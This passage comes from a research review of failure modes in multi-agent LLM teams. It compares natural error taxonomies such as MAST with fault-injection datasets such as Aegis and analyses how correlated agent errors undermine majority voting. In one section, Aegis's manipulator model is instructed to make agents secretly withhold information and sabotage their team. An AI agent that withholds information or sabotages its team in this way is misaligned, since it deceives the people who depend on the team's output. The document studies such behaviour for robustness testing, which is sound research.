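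The phone agent may not have known the format, although "withholding" implies that it did and kept it back. It used the email address itself, so it may never have taken in that line of the documentation. If so, it was sincerely reporting what it believed. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can also result from an agent ignoring a message or losing its context, and that these causes can look alike in a trace.

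Deleting the phone-number requirement from a correct message would not reproduce such a misunderstanding, because the phone agent would still have the right information about the format.

Another way to label a trace is to identify the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step where it happened. Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues did this in 2025 for Who&When, a dataset of failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an overview by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), reports that Who&When has 184 annotations from 127 systems. These labels are useful for repairing a team because they locate the error, but they don't classify it, so they can't show how common each type of error is.

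The location of the error is also debatable, as it was in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed. A different message from the supervisor at step 1, or from the phone agent at step 4, might have prevented the phone login from failing. Blaming step 1 would mean blaming the supervisor, which had not seen the documentation.

### Behaviour, causes and outcomes

MAST's modes describe behaviour visible in a trace, but its category names also suggest causes. When a user asked ChatDev for a Wordle game with a new word each day, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words, and did so again after the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list. This is clearly a failure to follow the task specification, which MAST puts under system design. But the cause could be how ChatDev passes requirements between agents, or the underlying model could be poor at following instructions.

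Cemri and colleagues argue that team design often causes failures, and they tested this by changing ChatDev while keeping the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4% (three more tasks), and a workflow that repeats until a senior agent approves the reviews raised it to 40.6% (five more than the original). On the standard HumanEval programming problems, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. Design evidently contributes to failures, but these experiments are too small to show how much of the 44.2% it explains.

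A run can also receive several labels, so a run that goes wrong in many ways affects the type mix more than a run with one fatal mistake. Teams running on CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, averaged 6.9 labels per run. If the October tally adds up all the labels, these 200 runs count for far more than their 12% share of the traces. Some labels may also describe the same error. Correlations between modes reach 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

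The labels also appear in runs that succeed. AG2 averaged about 2.2 labels per run on school maths problems, although it answers roughly 84% of such problems correctly. In ChatDev, o1 assigned the label for incorrect verification to 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, it assigned the label for violating the task specification to 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones.

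Cemri and colleagues conclude that some failure modes are more "fatal" than others, because information withholding and failing to recognize when to stop appeared only in failed runs. The idea is reasonable, but the reported percentages are consistent with just 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. With those counts, information withholding appeared in one failed run of each team and failure to recognize when to stop in two, so either could easily have appeared in a few more successful runs.

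The list is also incomplete. None of its 14 modes covers output in the wrong format, which *MASLab* (2025), a codebase that brings together many designs for agent teams, found to be a major problem. When AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for about a fifth of failures on one set of hard science questions and 57% on a set of maths problems. Often the model did not follow the required format when listing the agents it wanted to recruit. An annotator could file these errors under disobeying the task specification, but that would group errors as different as a misplaced bracket and a fixed word list in Wordle.

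Failures of a whole group can also be hard to classify. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose agents anchored on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus. The closest match for this failure in MAST was information withholding, although no agent in that account had obviously withheld anything.

### What goes wrong when agents debate

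A much larger collection of failed runs appeared in October 2026. Pitre and colleagues studied debates in which three, five or seven agents first answer a question separately, then see one another's answers, explanations and confidence, and may revise their own. A standard debate ends when the agents agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a moderator picks an answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The models were all open-weight, so anyone can download them, and ranged in size from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

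Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. The 332 they left out ended after a single round and are probably the clearest cases of agents sharing a mistake from the start.

GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling. Pitre and colleagues also compared a sample of 500 successful debates from the six non-programming datasets with failed debates from the same datasets. A debate can fall into several categories, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

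| Category | All 3,211 failed debates | Failed debates from the six datasets | 500 successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: failing to repair an error or keep a correction | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus: agreeing too early, or drifting between answers | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination: poor moderation or division of roles | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence: missing, misreading or ignoring evidence | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
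| Reasoning: misreading the task or drawing a bad inference | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication: failing to share or challenge information | 14.2% | 18% | 35% |

The 94.9% figure for recovery largely follows from how Pitre and colleagues chose the debates. They define a recovery failure as one in which the group does not detect or repair an error, or does not keep the better-supported answer. Anyone who already knows that a debate ended with the wrong answer will nearly always be able to find such a failure. The percentages also depend on whether one counts debates or labels. The failed debates received about 4.7 labels each, and recovery errors make up only 34% of all the labels.

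The comparison with successful debates is more informative. Of those 500 debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but agents persistently used a wrong interpretation in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main difference is whether agents recover from mistakes, not whether they make them. If they are right, that supports using fault injection, which tests recovery.

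However, GPT-5.4-nano's instructions for labelling the failed debates presupposed a failure, while it labelled the successful ones without knowing the outcome. This probably inflates the gap in recovery errors and may also explain why communication errors look more common in successful debates. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

The categories have better support. Three people described the errors in each of 200 failed debates in their own words before they saw the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fit one of its detailed labels. The automatic labels also matched the humans' final labels well. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.84 for the detailed labels and 0.91 for the broad categories.

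The errors depended heavily on the task. Calculation errors appeared in 25.9% of failed debates about financial reports and 2.7% of other failed debates. In one set of programming tasks, agents missed a special case in 27.9% of failures, compared with 3.0% of failures on other tasks. Giving agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the overall failure rate.

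Some natural errors look like infrastructure faults. In 46.3% of debates, at least one agent failed to give a definite answer, and 36.9% of these non-answers were blank. To a teammate, a blank reply would look much the same as an empty response that AgentChaos injects.

These are all debates about questions with a known answer, so they reveal little about teams that divide a long project or pass files and tool results to one another. MAST's traces cover more of that work, which is one reason the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

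### Failures that look like answers

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a testing suite with 12 ready-made agent teams. Its failure analysis focuses on three question-answering designs, run on six models from Google and OpenAI. Missing or insufficiently detailed answers made up 47.6% of failures, wrong facts 27.7%, empty answers 16.0%, software exceptions 6.4% and timeouts 1.9%. Ma, Chen and colleagues describe about 75% of the failures as silent, because the run finishes normally with a plausible answer that is wrong or unusable.

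An obvious symptom can have an unexpected cause. In the Plan-and-Execute design, one agent carries out steps and another revises the plan. In some runs, the first agent found the correct answer, but the second kept rejecting it until time ran out. Someone who saw only the timeout might blame a slow server. Under MAST, such a run could count as incorrect verification, step repetition and failure to recognize when to stop.

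Ma and colleagues also asked several language models to classify the same failures, and the models often disagreed about the type. In one run, a team said that its tools could not find which country a politician came from. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as an empty answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classed it as a wrong fact. Both models had the team's response, the correct answer and the same definitions. The measured mix of failure types can therefore change with the model that labels them, even when the team's behaviour stays the same.

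### Different teams and newer models

Most of MAST's traces come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and GPT-4o alone accounts for 44% of them. The best-controlled comparison between models uses 400 traces, in which ChatDev and MetaGPT each attempted the same 100 programming tasks with CodeLlama-7b and again with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is larger and about a year newer. The table shows how many of each 100 runs contained each failure mode, according to o1.

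| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| Loss of conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Conversation reset | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
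| No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

With Qwen, the teams averaged 2.5 labels per run instead of 6.9, and they rarely lost track of the conversation or drifted off the task. ChatDev still repeated steps and failed to recognize when to stop in almost every run. MetaGPT mostly overcame both problems but stopped too early in nearly half of its runs, more often than with the weaker model.

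Over all 14 modes, the total variation distance between ChatDev's and MetaGPT's mixes of error types is 0.58 with Qwen and only 0.19 with CodeLlama. A weak model may fail in so many ways that the team's design has little visible effect on the mix, while a better model may make mainly the errors that the design encourages. Two models are not enough to establish this. Still, a distance of 0.58 means that an experimenter who wants to copy natural errors needs the mix from the team under test, because the average over seven teams may fit it badly.

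Cemri and colleagues also ran MetaGPT with the strongest models in MAST, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude, but both models had many verification failures. Pitre and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model had no statistically detectable effect on premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections in the debates they compared.

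In tests by Ma and colleagues, models failed in different ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite tended to give incomplete answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o-mini confidently stated wrong facts. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate of the six models, with a median of 81%, but the smaller GPT-5-nano reached only 65%, below GPT-4o-mini's 71%.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. If the change from CodeLlama to Qwen is any guide, teams running on current models should lose track of their conversations less often, and a larger share of their remaining errors should involve checking and stopping. That is far from certain, because people also give stronger models longer tasks, which offer more opportunities to forget an earlier requirement.

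## Do injected faults match natural errors in kind and proportion?

Fault-injection tools reproduce a few kinds of natural error directly. For the rest, they mostly rely on the agents reacting badly to an injected fault. This is fairly easy to check against MAST, whose 14 failure modes come from teams that nobody had interfered with. Proportions are harder to compare with MAST's percentages, since most of the tools have no fixed mix of faults. The exception is Aegis, a dataset of injected errors that uses MAST's list of modes.

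### Which failure modes can injection produce?

In the table below, an error is "direct" if the injector puts it into the trace, as when MAS-FIRE deletes a constraint from a plan. An error is "indirect" if the injector only creates a situation in which an agent may make it. For example, a vague task gives an agent a reason to ask a question, but the error occurs only if the agent doesn't ask. The entries are judgements based on how the developers used their tools, and a few could reasonably be different.

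The last column covers AgentChaos, AgentChaosBench, ReliabilityBench and the communication faults that Zhou and colleagues injected. It also covers *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which injects timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed data formats, partial responses, stale context and contradictory evidence. In a separate test, the paper replaces a correct tool result with a plausible wrong one.

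| Failure mode | AutoInject and AutoTransform | MAS-FIRE | Runtime faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Direct: a line that does the wrong thing | Direct: a plan without a required constraint | Indirect: a truncated message that omits a requirement |
| Disobeying the role specification | None | Indirect: one agent with two conflicting roles | Indirect: a request sent to the wrong agent |
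| Step repetition | None | Indirect: duplicated or looped messages | Indirect: a lost reply that prompts a retry |
| Loss of conversation history | None | Direct: deleted messages | Indirect: an overlong context |
| Unaware of termination conditions | None | Indirect: messages returned to their sender | None |
| Conversation reset | None | Indirect: deleted messages | Indirect: an overlong context |
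| Failing to ask for clarification | None | Indirect: a vague task | Indirect: a message with evidence missing |
| Task derailment | Indirect: an irrelevant line | Indirect: messages meant for other agents | Indirect: a request sent to the wrong agent |
| Information withholding | None | Direct: a plan without details that the next agent needs | Direct: a dropped or truncated message |
| Ignoring another agent's input | None | Indirect: one agent's messages deleted from the history | Indirect: a dropped message |
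| Reasoning–action mismatch | Direct: code that contradicts the agent's explanation | Direct: a different tool from the one the agent chose | Direct: a call sent to the wrong tool |
| Premature termination | None | None | Indirect: a cut-off answer that looks complete |
| No or incomplete verification | None | Indirect: an order to trust another agent | Direct: a bypassed safety check |
| Incorrect verification | Indirect: a wrong line that a tester may approve | Indirect: one agent that both writes and tests the code | Indirect: a plausible but false tool result |

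Only five of the 14 modes have a direct entry, and they make up 37% of the labels in MAST's October 2025 tally and 40% in the March one. The other nine include stopping too early, failing to ask for clarification and repeating steps, which was the most common mode in October. MAS-FIRE's vague tasks come closest to testing whether agents ask for clarification, but the teams in that experiment had no way to ask.

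The gaps exist partly because many MAST modes are omissions or bad decisions, and corrupting a message is easier than suppressing a question that an agent would have asked. Huang and colleagues also made only the agents that did the work faulty. AutoTransform could presumably make a tester careless, which would fill some of the empty cells in the AutoTransform column. An injector could also forge a message that the task is finished.

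*LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for agent teams, includes a similar mapping of its own test failures, which range from hallucinations to attacks that plant instructions in an agent's input. Most fall under system design and misalignment, with little coverage of verification. It lists every misalignment mode as relevant except failing to ask for clarification.

Reasoning–action mismatch has three direct entries, but this is largely a side effect of how faults are injected. If an injector changes a tool call after the agent has explained its choice, the trace will contain a mismatch even if the experimenter only wanted to study wrong tool choices. An agent that picks the wrong tool by mistake will usually give reasons for picking it, so its reasoning and action will match.

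### Errors that do not fit the list

AutoInject's typical faults, such as off-by-one errors and wrong calculations, are hard to classify in MAST, which has no mode for such plain mistakes. The table lists them under disobeying the task specification, since a function that charges for too few days breaks a stated requirement. But an annotator might instead label only the tester's failure to catch the mistake.

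Natural errors cause the same difficulty. In one run from Who&When, a team had to find supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago that sell ready-to-eat salads for under $15. An agent assumed that a mile contains 20 blocks, when it contains about 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, and the team wrongly concluded that no supermarket qualified. None of the 14 modes describes this factual error well.

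MAST also leaves out wrongly formatted output, but the injectors include it. AgentChaos returns responses in the wrong format, and Jia and colleagues break the syntax of tool calls in MAS-FIRE. AgentVerse makes format errors without injection, and they account for 53% of its wrong outputs on a general knowledge test in *MASLab*. MAST has no mode for server errors, rate limits or delays either, because they are not things an agent does.

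Natural failure modes also depend on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes teams whose agents keep private contexts instead of sharing a workspace. Some of their failure modes, such as "undiscovered capability", have no MAST counterpart. The paper also argues that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset depend on a shared process and so do not arise in these teams. That seems a little strong for step repetition, since an agent with a private context can still repeat itself. If the paper is right, though, an injector that imposes these three modes, which account for 20.7% of MAST's October labels, would test such teams for problems they don't have.

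### How Aegis produces its errors

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, avoid the gaps in coverage by injecting all 14 MAST modes on purpose. Their dataset has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 injected errors, from six agent teams working on maths, science, programming, general knowledge and assistant tasks. They built it to train models that diagnose failures, which they then also tested on natural ones. The procedure has four steps:

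1. A team attempts a task using GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Kong and colleagues keep the run only if the team succeeds.
2. An injection plan names the agents that will err and the MAST modes that each of them will show.
3. The team attempts the task again. When a chosen agent's turn comes, a second language model, called the manipulator, either alters what the agent reads or replaces what it wrote.
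4. If the team now fails, the run enters the dataset with the plan as its label. If the team still succeeds, Kong and colleagues discard the run.

In the rental team, a plan might assign premature termination to the coder. The manipulator could then change the coder's input so that the coder stops before handling the rule about charging both days. If the tester sends the function back and the coder repairs it, the run does not count.

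The failure rate of runs with injected faults ranged from 34.1% for DyLAN, a team whose connections change during the run, to 76.5% for a three-agent debate. These rates usually reflect several faulty agents at once. Kong and colleagues targeted an average of 3.6 of MacNet's four agents and 1.9 of the three debaters. They targeted a single agent only in Magentic-One, which has five.

Kong and colleagues argue that their errors are realistic because MAST's modes come from natural failures. The names of the errors are realistic, but the manipulator's instructions exaggerate what the names describe. For step repetition, the manipulator has to create loops that never end. For information withholding, it has to make the agent "SECRETLY withhold critical information" and to sabotage the team's success. MAST's phone agent, by contrast, may never have taken in the login format that it failed to mention.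 The instructions also require the agent to fail in every mode. Aegis's errors, like AutoTransform's, therefore resemble sabotage more than ordinary mistakes.

People can at least recognize the modes. Three experts who had not seen the labels classified the root cause in 100 of the runs. Their agreement with one another was 0.85 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and their average agreement with the Aegis labels was 0.81. However, an exaggerated error is probably easier to recognize than a natural one.

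### Keeping only the runs that fail

Natural errors often do no lasting harm, as in most of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to traces of agents that carry out investigations and reports incorrect verification in 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 43% with Kimi K2 and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The shares in failed runs were 66%, 83% and 94%. (The paper also lists how common the different modes are, but the percentages match MAST's October tally to the decimal place, so they are probably a reprint rather than an independent count.)

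Aegis contains no runs in which a team recovered, so it can show what a failed run looks like but not how often teams recover from a given error, which a robustness test must measure. The filter also removes the milder examples within each mode, because a briefly repeated step is less likely to ruin the answer than an endless loop.

It can also change the type mix. Suppose that a share $p_i$ of the injected errors belongs to mode $i$, and that an error of this mode makes the team fail with probability $f_i$. With one error per run, the share of mode $i$ among the runs that remain is

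$$q_i = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

An experimenter might inject 1,000 dropped requirements and 1,000 repeated steps, then keep only the fatal faults. If 80% of the dropped requirements and 10% of the repeated steps are fatal, 800 dropped requirements and 100 repeated steps remain. The share of dropped requirements has risen from 50% to 89%.

Kong and colleagues do not report how many errors of each mode they injected before the filter, so the filter's effect on the mix is unknown. The filtered mix is surprisingly even, with each of the 14 modes making up between 6.1% and 9.3% of the total. If the mix was also even before the filter, all the modes must have been about equally likely to survive it. That would be odd for natural errors, but it makes sense here because the manipulator is instructed to make every error fatal, whatever its mode. Aegis runs also contain 2.6 errors on average,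 so a harmless error stays in the dataset, labelled as a cause of the failure, whenever another error in the same run is fatal.

### How far apart are the mixes?

Neither Kong and colleagues nor Cemri and colleagues calculate the distance between their two mixes, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. The total variation distance is the share of labels that would have to move to other modes to make the two mixes identical.

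| Failure mode | Aegis errors | Aegis share | MAST share, October 2025 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 2,310 | 9.3% | 11.8% | −2.5 |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1,824 | 7.3% | 1.5% | +5.8 |
| Step repetition | 1,626 | 6.5% | 15.7% | −9.2 |
| Loss of conversation history | 1,654 | 6.7% | 2.8% | +3.9 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 2,177 | 8.8% | 12.4% | −3.6 |
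| Conversation reset | 1,869 | 7.5% | 2.2% | +5.3 |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 1,758 | 7.1% | 6.8% | +0.3 |
| Task derailment | 1,823 | 7.3% | 7.4% | −0.1 |
| Information withholding | 1,713 | 6.9% | 0.8% | +6.1 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1,660 | 6.7% | 1.9% | +4.8 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 1,513 | 6.1% | 13.2% | −7.1 |
| Premature termination | 1,647 | 6.6% | 6.2% | +0.4 |
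| No or incomplete verification | 1,618 | 6.5% | 8.2% | −1.7 |
| Incorrect verification | 1,651 | 6.6% | 9.1% | −2.5 |

The absolute differences add up to 53.3 percentage points, and half of that gives a distance of about 0.27. Kong and colleagues would have to relabel about 6,600 of their 24,843 errors to match MAST. Aegis has far too many of the modes that are rare in natural errors, with more than eight times MAST's share of information withholding, and too few of the common ones, such as step repetition.

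Over the three categories, the Aegis shares are 38.6% system design, 41.6% misalignment and 19.8% verification, compared with MAST's 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|38.6-44.2| + |41.6-32.3| + |19.8-23.5|\right) = 9.3 \text{ points}$$

The distance drops to 0.09 because differences within a category partly cancel out. For example, Aegis has too little step repetition and too many agents that disobey their roles, but both modes belong to the system design category. Grouping modes cannot increase the distance, so a close match between broad categories is weak evidence of a close match in kind.

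A distance of 0.27 means little without something to compare it with. MAST's March and October tallies are an obvious choice, and an April 2025 version of the paper has a third tally covering more than 200 traces. A mix that gives every mode an equal share is also a useful benchmark, because it contains no information about natural errors.

| Mixes compared | Distance over 14 modes | Distance over three categories |
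|---|---|---|
| Aegis and MAST, October | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Aegis and MAST, April | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Aegis and MAST, March | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| MAST, October and March | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| MAST, April and March | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| MAST, October and April | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Equal shares and MAST, October | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Equal shares and MAST, March | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Aegis differs from the natural tallies about as much as the March tally differs from the other two. This is weak evidence that Aegis falls within the normal range of natural variation, because a tally with equal shares of each error type would be just as close. The even spread of errors in Aegis may still suit its purpose, since a model that learns to diagnose errors needs enough examples of the rare ones.

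The mix of natural errors varies so much that injected faults have no single target to match. The March tally's small size explains only part of its distance from the others, since chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.07 with 382 independent labels. Specific teams differ even more, as ChatDev and MetaGPT did with Qwen. In another comparison, where both teams used the same model and tasks, ChatDev received 118 labels for system design, 116 for misalignment and 30 for verification, while MetaGPT received 38, 47 and 77. The distance between them is 0.36 over just three categories, about four times the distance between Aegis and the October tally.

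Errors outside the taxonomy can widen the gap. Aegis has no separate mode for format errors, and AgentVerse is one of its six teams. In *MASLab*, 57% of AgentVerse's errors on one set of maths problems were format errors. If a team's natural errors include that share of format errors, any injected mix without them is at least 0.57 away from the natural one. The 57% figure comes from a different model, so it may not hold for AgentVerse with GPT-4o-mini.

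The distance also limits how much a wrong mix can distort a test result. Suppose a team recovers from between 40% and 60% of errors, depending on the mode. Switching from the Aegis mix to MAST's could then change its average recovery rate by at most 0.27 × 20, or about 5 percentage points. If the team always recovers from some modes and never from others, the change could be as large as 27 points. Both limits assume that the team handles an injected error exactly as it would handle a natural error of the same mode, which is a much bigger assumption than that the proportions are right.

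### Do the traces look alike?

Kong and colleagues also tested realism by comparing the text of whole traces. They removed giveaways such as timestamps and file paths from 600 Aegis traces and from the MAST and Who&When traces. They then used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

They measured how well the injected traces separate from the natural ones with the silhouette score. For a single trace, let $a$ be its average distance to the other traces in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the traces in the other group:

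$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The dataset's score is the average over all traces. It is close to 1 if the groups form two separate clusters and close to 0 if they overlap. Kong and colleagues obtained 0.11, the score of a trace whose average distance is 0.80 to the other traces in its own group and 0.90 to those in the other group.

That is a low score, but the natural group combines two quite different datasets, MAST and Who&When. Their differences increase $a$ for the natural traces, which lowers the score even if the Aegis traces form a fairly tight cluster.

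The other measure, centroid distance, is the distance between the average embeddings of two datasets. Aegis was 0.521 from one natural dataset and 0.398 from the other, while the two natural datasets were 0.490 apart. Kong and colleagues conclude that Aegis differs from natural data no more than natural datasets differ from each other. This is roughly true of the averages, but two datasets can have the same average even if no trace in one resembles any trace in the other.

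Text embeddings mainly reflect a trace's topic and the agents' writing style. They can reveal an obvious artefact, such as injected messages in a style no agent would use, so it is mildly reassuring that Aegis does not stand out. They are poor at detecting the errors themselves. A trace in which the rental team's coder writes `end - start` would have almost the same embedding as one with `end - start + 1`. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also uses only the first 256 word fragments of a text, a tiny part of a typical MAST trace. Unless Kong and colleagues split the traces into shorter pieces, which they do not mention, they mostly compared opening instructions.

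The successful runs from the first step of the Aegis procedure would have made a good control, because they involve the same teams and tasks as the Aegis traces but contain no injected errors. If these runs were just as close to the natural failures as the Aegis traces are, the injected errors would not explain the closeness.

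## Do agents in a team make their mistakes independently?

Agents in a team usually don't make their mistakes independently. Even unrelated language models often give the same wrong answer to a question, and agents in a team may also run on the same model, follow the same instructions and read each other's messages. Most injection protocols make only one agent faulty, so they test how a team copes with an error that the other agents don't share.

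### Different models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets. Two are public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

For each pair of models on the HuggingFace and Helm leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models that picked wrong options at random would match 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, and 33.3% of the time on Helm, where they have four. The actual averages were 42.3% and 60%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

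Models from the same company made matching errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm after adjustment for other factors. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than those of two average models. If that trend has continued, today's much stronger models share a larger proportion of their mistakes, though they make fewer overall.

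In the CV test, Kim and colleagues correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

Flawed questions also explain some of the agreement in the leaderboard figures. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. He considers such questions exceptional, and they are too few to explain Kim and colleagues' averages. Tempting wrong options probably explain more, since models agree more often than random guessing would predict when one wrong answer looks much better than the rest.

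These measurements all come from single models working alone, but they bear on teams in which one agent checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked as correct the mistakes it shared with them. The overstatement was especially large for models from the same company.

### Five agents and a vote

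Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} = 0.058$$

or 5.8% of the time. Now suppose that half the time the agents answer independently, and half the time all five share one draw, so that they are all right or all wrong together. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5. The majority is now wrong 12.9% of the time:

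$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.058 = 0.129$$

If an experimenter instead makes one of the five agents faulty and the other four are always right, the right answer wins every vote by at least 4 to 1.

All of this assumes that wrong agents give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. When many wrong answers are possible, three wrong agents may disagree with each other, and the two right ones can still win the vote.

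Real teammates also make their own mistakes. The table shows what happens if an experimenter forces one of the five agents to be wrong while the other four answer as they would have anyway. The robustness score counts only the tasks the team solves without the fault.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong without injection | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Majority wrong with one faulty agent | 18.1% | 19.0% |
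| Robustness score | 87% | 93% |

A test that makes one agent faulty can rank the worse team first. The team with correlated errors is wrong more than twice as often on ordinary tasks, yet it scores higher on robustness. This is because an injected error changes the result only if exactly two of the other agents are already wrong, and agents that tend to be right or wrong together rarely split that way.

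*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) underestimates how much correlation matters. It uses the same formula as the second calculation above, but concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard, which allows 3.4 failures per million. This can't be right, because the formula gives such a team an error rate of at least 0.99 × 5%, or nearly 5%. To meet the standard, the correlation would have to be below 0.0001.

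### Hard tasks make separate programs fail together

Agents' errors can coincide even if the agents don't communicate or run on the same model. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for N-version programming, in which several people or groups write the same program separately and the programs' majority vote decides the output.

They imagine a large population of programmers and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of their programs that fail on input $x$. If one picks two programs and an input $X$ at random, the probability that both fail is

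$$E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

If programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The second term is the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if practically every input is equally likely to cause a program to fail. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will on average fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

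Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But they land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the condition affects them both.

The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose the five agents are always right on two thirds of their tasks and each wrong 60% of the time on the rest. Each agent is still wrong 20% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is again 0.5, but the majority is now wrong 22.8% of the time, so the vote is worse than a single agent. Most agents tend to be wrong on the hard tasks, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely there. The pairwise correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how well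 a vote will work, since the majority was wrong 12.9% of the time in the earlier example with the same correlation.

Voting can still help a great deal when programs don't fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail, and a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with the more than five orders of magnitude expected if failures were independent.

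Differences in task difficulty also affect experiments that inject faults only into tasks the team has already solved, as MAS-FIRE and Aegis do. In the example with hard and easy tasks, a third of all tasks are hard, but only 14% of the solved ones are. These agents make mistakes together only on hard tasks, and the filter discards about two thirds of those.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a repeat with coding agents

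Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

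Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 inputs with joint failures would be expected if the versions failed independently.

As far as anyone knows, the students who wrote the programs had not copied from each other, and the faults they shared appeared in programs from both universities. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Other students forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

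Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small application and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson published a reply.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Of those, 27 never failed in a million runs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

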